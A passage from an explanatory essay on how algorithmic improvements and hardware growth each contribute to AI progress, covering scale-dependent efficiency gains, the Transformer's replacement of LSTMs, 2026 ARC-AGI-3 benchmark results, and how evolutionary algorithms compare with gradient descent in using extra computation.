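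Even this division assumes that algorithms and computation contribute separately. Economic models often make the same assumption. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, combines both in a single quantity called effective compute. If a new algorithm is three times as efficient, 10²⁶ FLOP count as 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI acknowledged that this leaves out the supply of data and the possibility that an algorithm's advantage depends on the scale at which it is used.

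A new algorithm's efficiency advantage over an old one can grow with scale, even if neither algorithm changes. Suppose that the reducible loss falls with computation C as C^(−0.10) for the old algorithm and as C^(−0.15) for the new one, and that they perform equally well at some small scale. With 100 times as much computation, the new algorithm does as well as the old one would with 1,000 times as much, so it is ten times as efficient. With a million times as much computation, it is a thousand times as efficient.

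*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that much of the recent gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on larger computers. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the others, but together these accounted for a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The Transformer would have brought only a modest improvement without large computers, which would have been much less useful if LSTMs had not been replaced.

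The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 are just as hard to divide among their causes. This test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and goal itself. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

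Computation that grows fivefold a year slightly more than doubles in six months, which cuts the reducible loss by about 12% according to the Chinchilla formula. Hardware may have contributed a lot, because a single developer's computation may have grown much faster than the average and small reductions in error can have large effects on long games. But developers also changed their algorithms, their data and the kinds of problem they trained their models on, and outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes.

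GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. Computation used in training cannot explain the 37-point difference, because the model was the same.

### Does evolution benefit more from extra hardware?

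Evolutionary algorithms are unusually easy to spread over many computers, because the computers need to exchange little more than fitness scores. Gradient descent needs fast connections between chips, because they have to combine gradients for every parameter at every step. Evolution can therefore use cheap, scattered or slow machines that would be of little use for training a large model by gradient descent.

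Evolution strategies can also benefit from more machines than gradient descent can. Gradient descent uses extra machines to average the gradient over more examples at once, but beyond a certain number of examples the average hardly improves. When an evolution strategy has a small population, its progress per step grows almost in proportion to the number of offspring it tests, so doubling the number of computers nearly doubles that progress.

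This advantage exists mostly because each test provides so little information. In the earlier example with a billion curved directions, a million times as much hardware would raise the population from 30 to 30 million. The gain per step would rise almost in proportion, but only to about 3% of the gain from following an exact slope. Using the same millionfold increase for gradient descent could, by the Chinchilla formula, cut a language model's reducible loss to about an eighth.

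Gradient descent can't directly use the hardware on problems with no slope to follow, so evolution competes there with random sampling, hand design and LLMs. How much evolution gains from more computation depends on the fitness landscape. In the digit-string example, ten times the computation allows a genome nearly ten times as long if every correct digit raises the score, but only 58% longer if the search has to make five changes at once.

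More chips also can't shorten the test of a single candidate. If each candidate has to learn for a week before it receives a score, 200 generations take almost four years, however many candidates are tested at the same time. Faster chips would help, but much of the recent growth in computing power has come from using more chips in parallel. Gradient descent has the same problem because its steps must run in sequence, but each step is usually much shorter than a candidate's learning period.

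Hardware growth lets systems such as AlphaEvolve test more programs at once and use better LLMs to propose them. The second benefit comes from gradient descent, which trained those LLMs.
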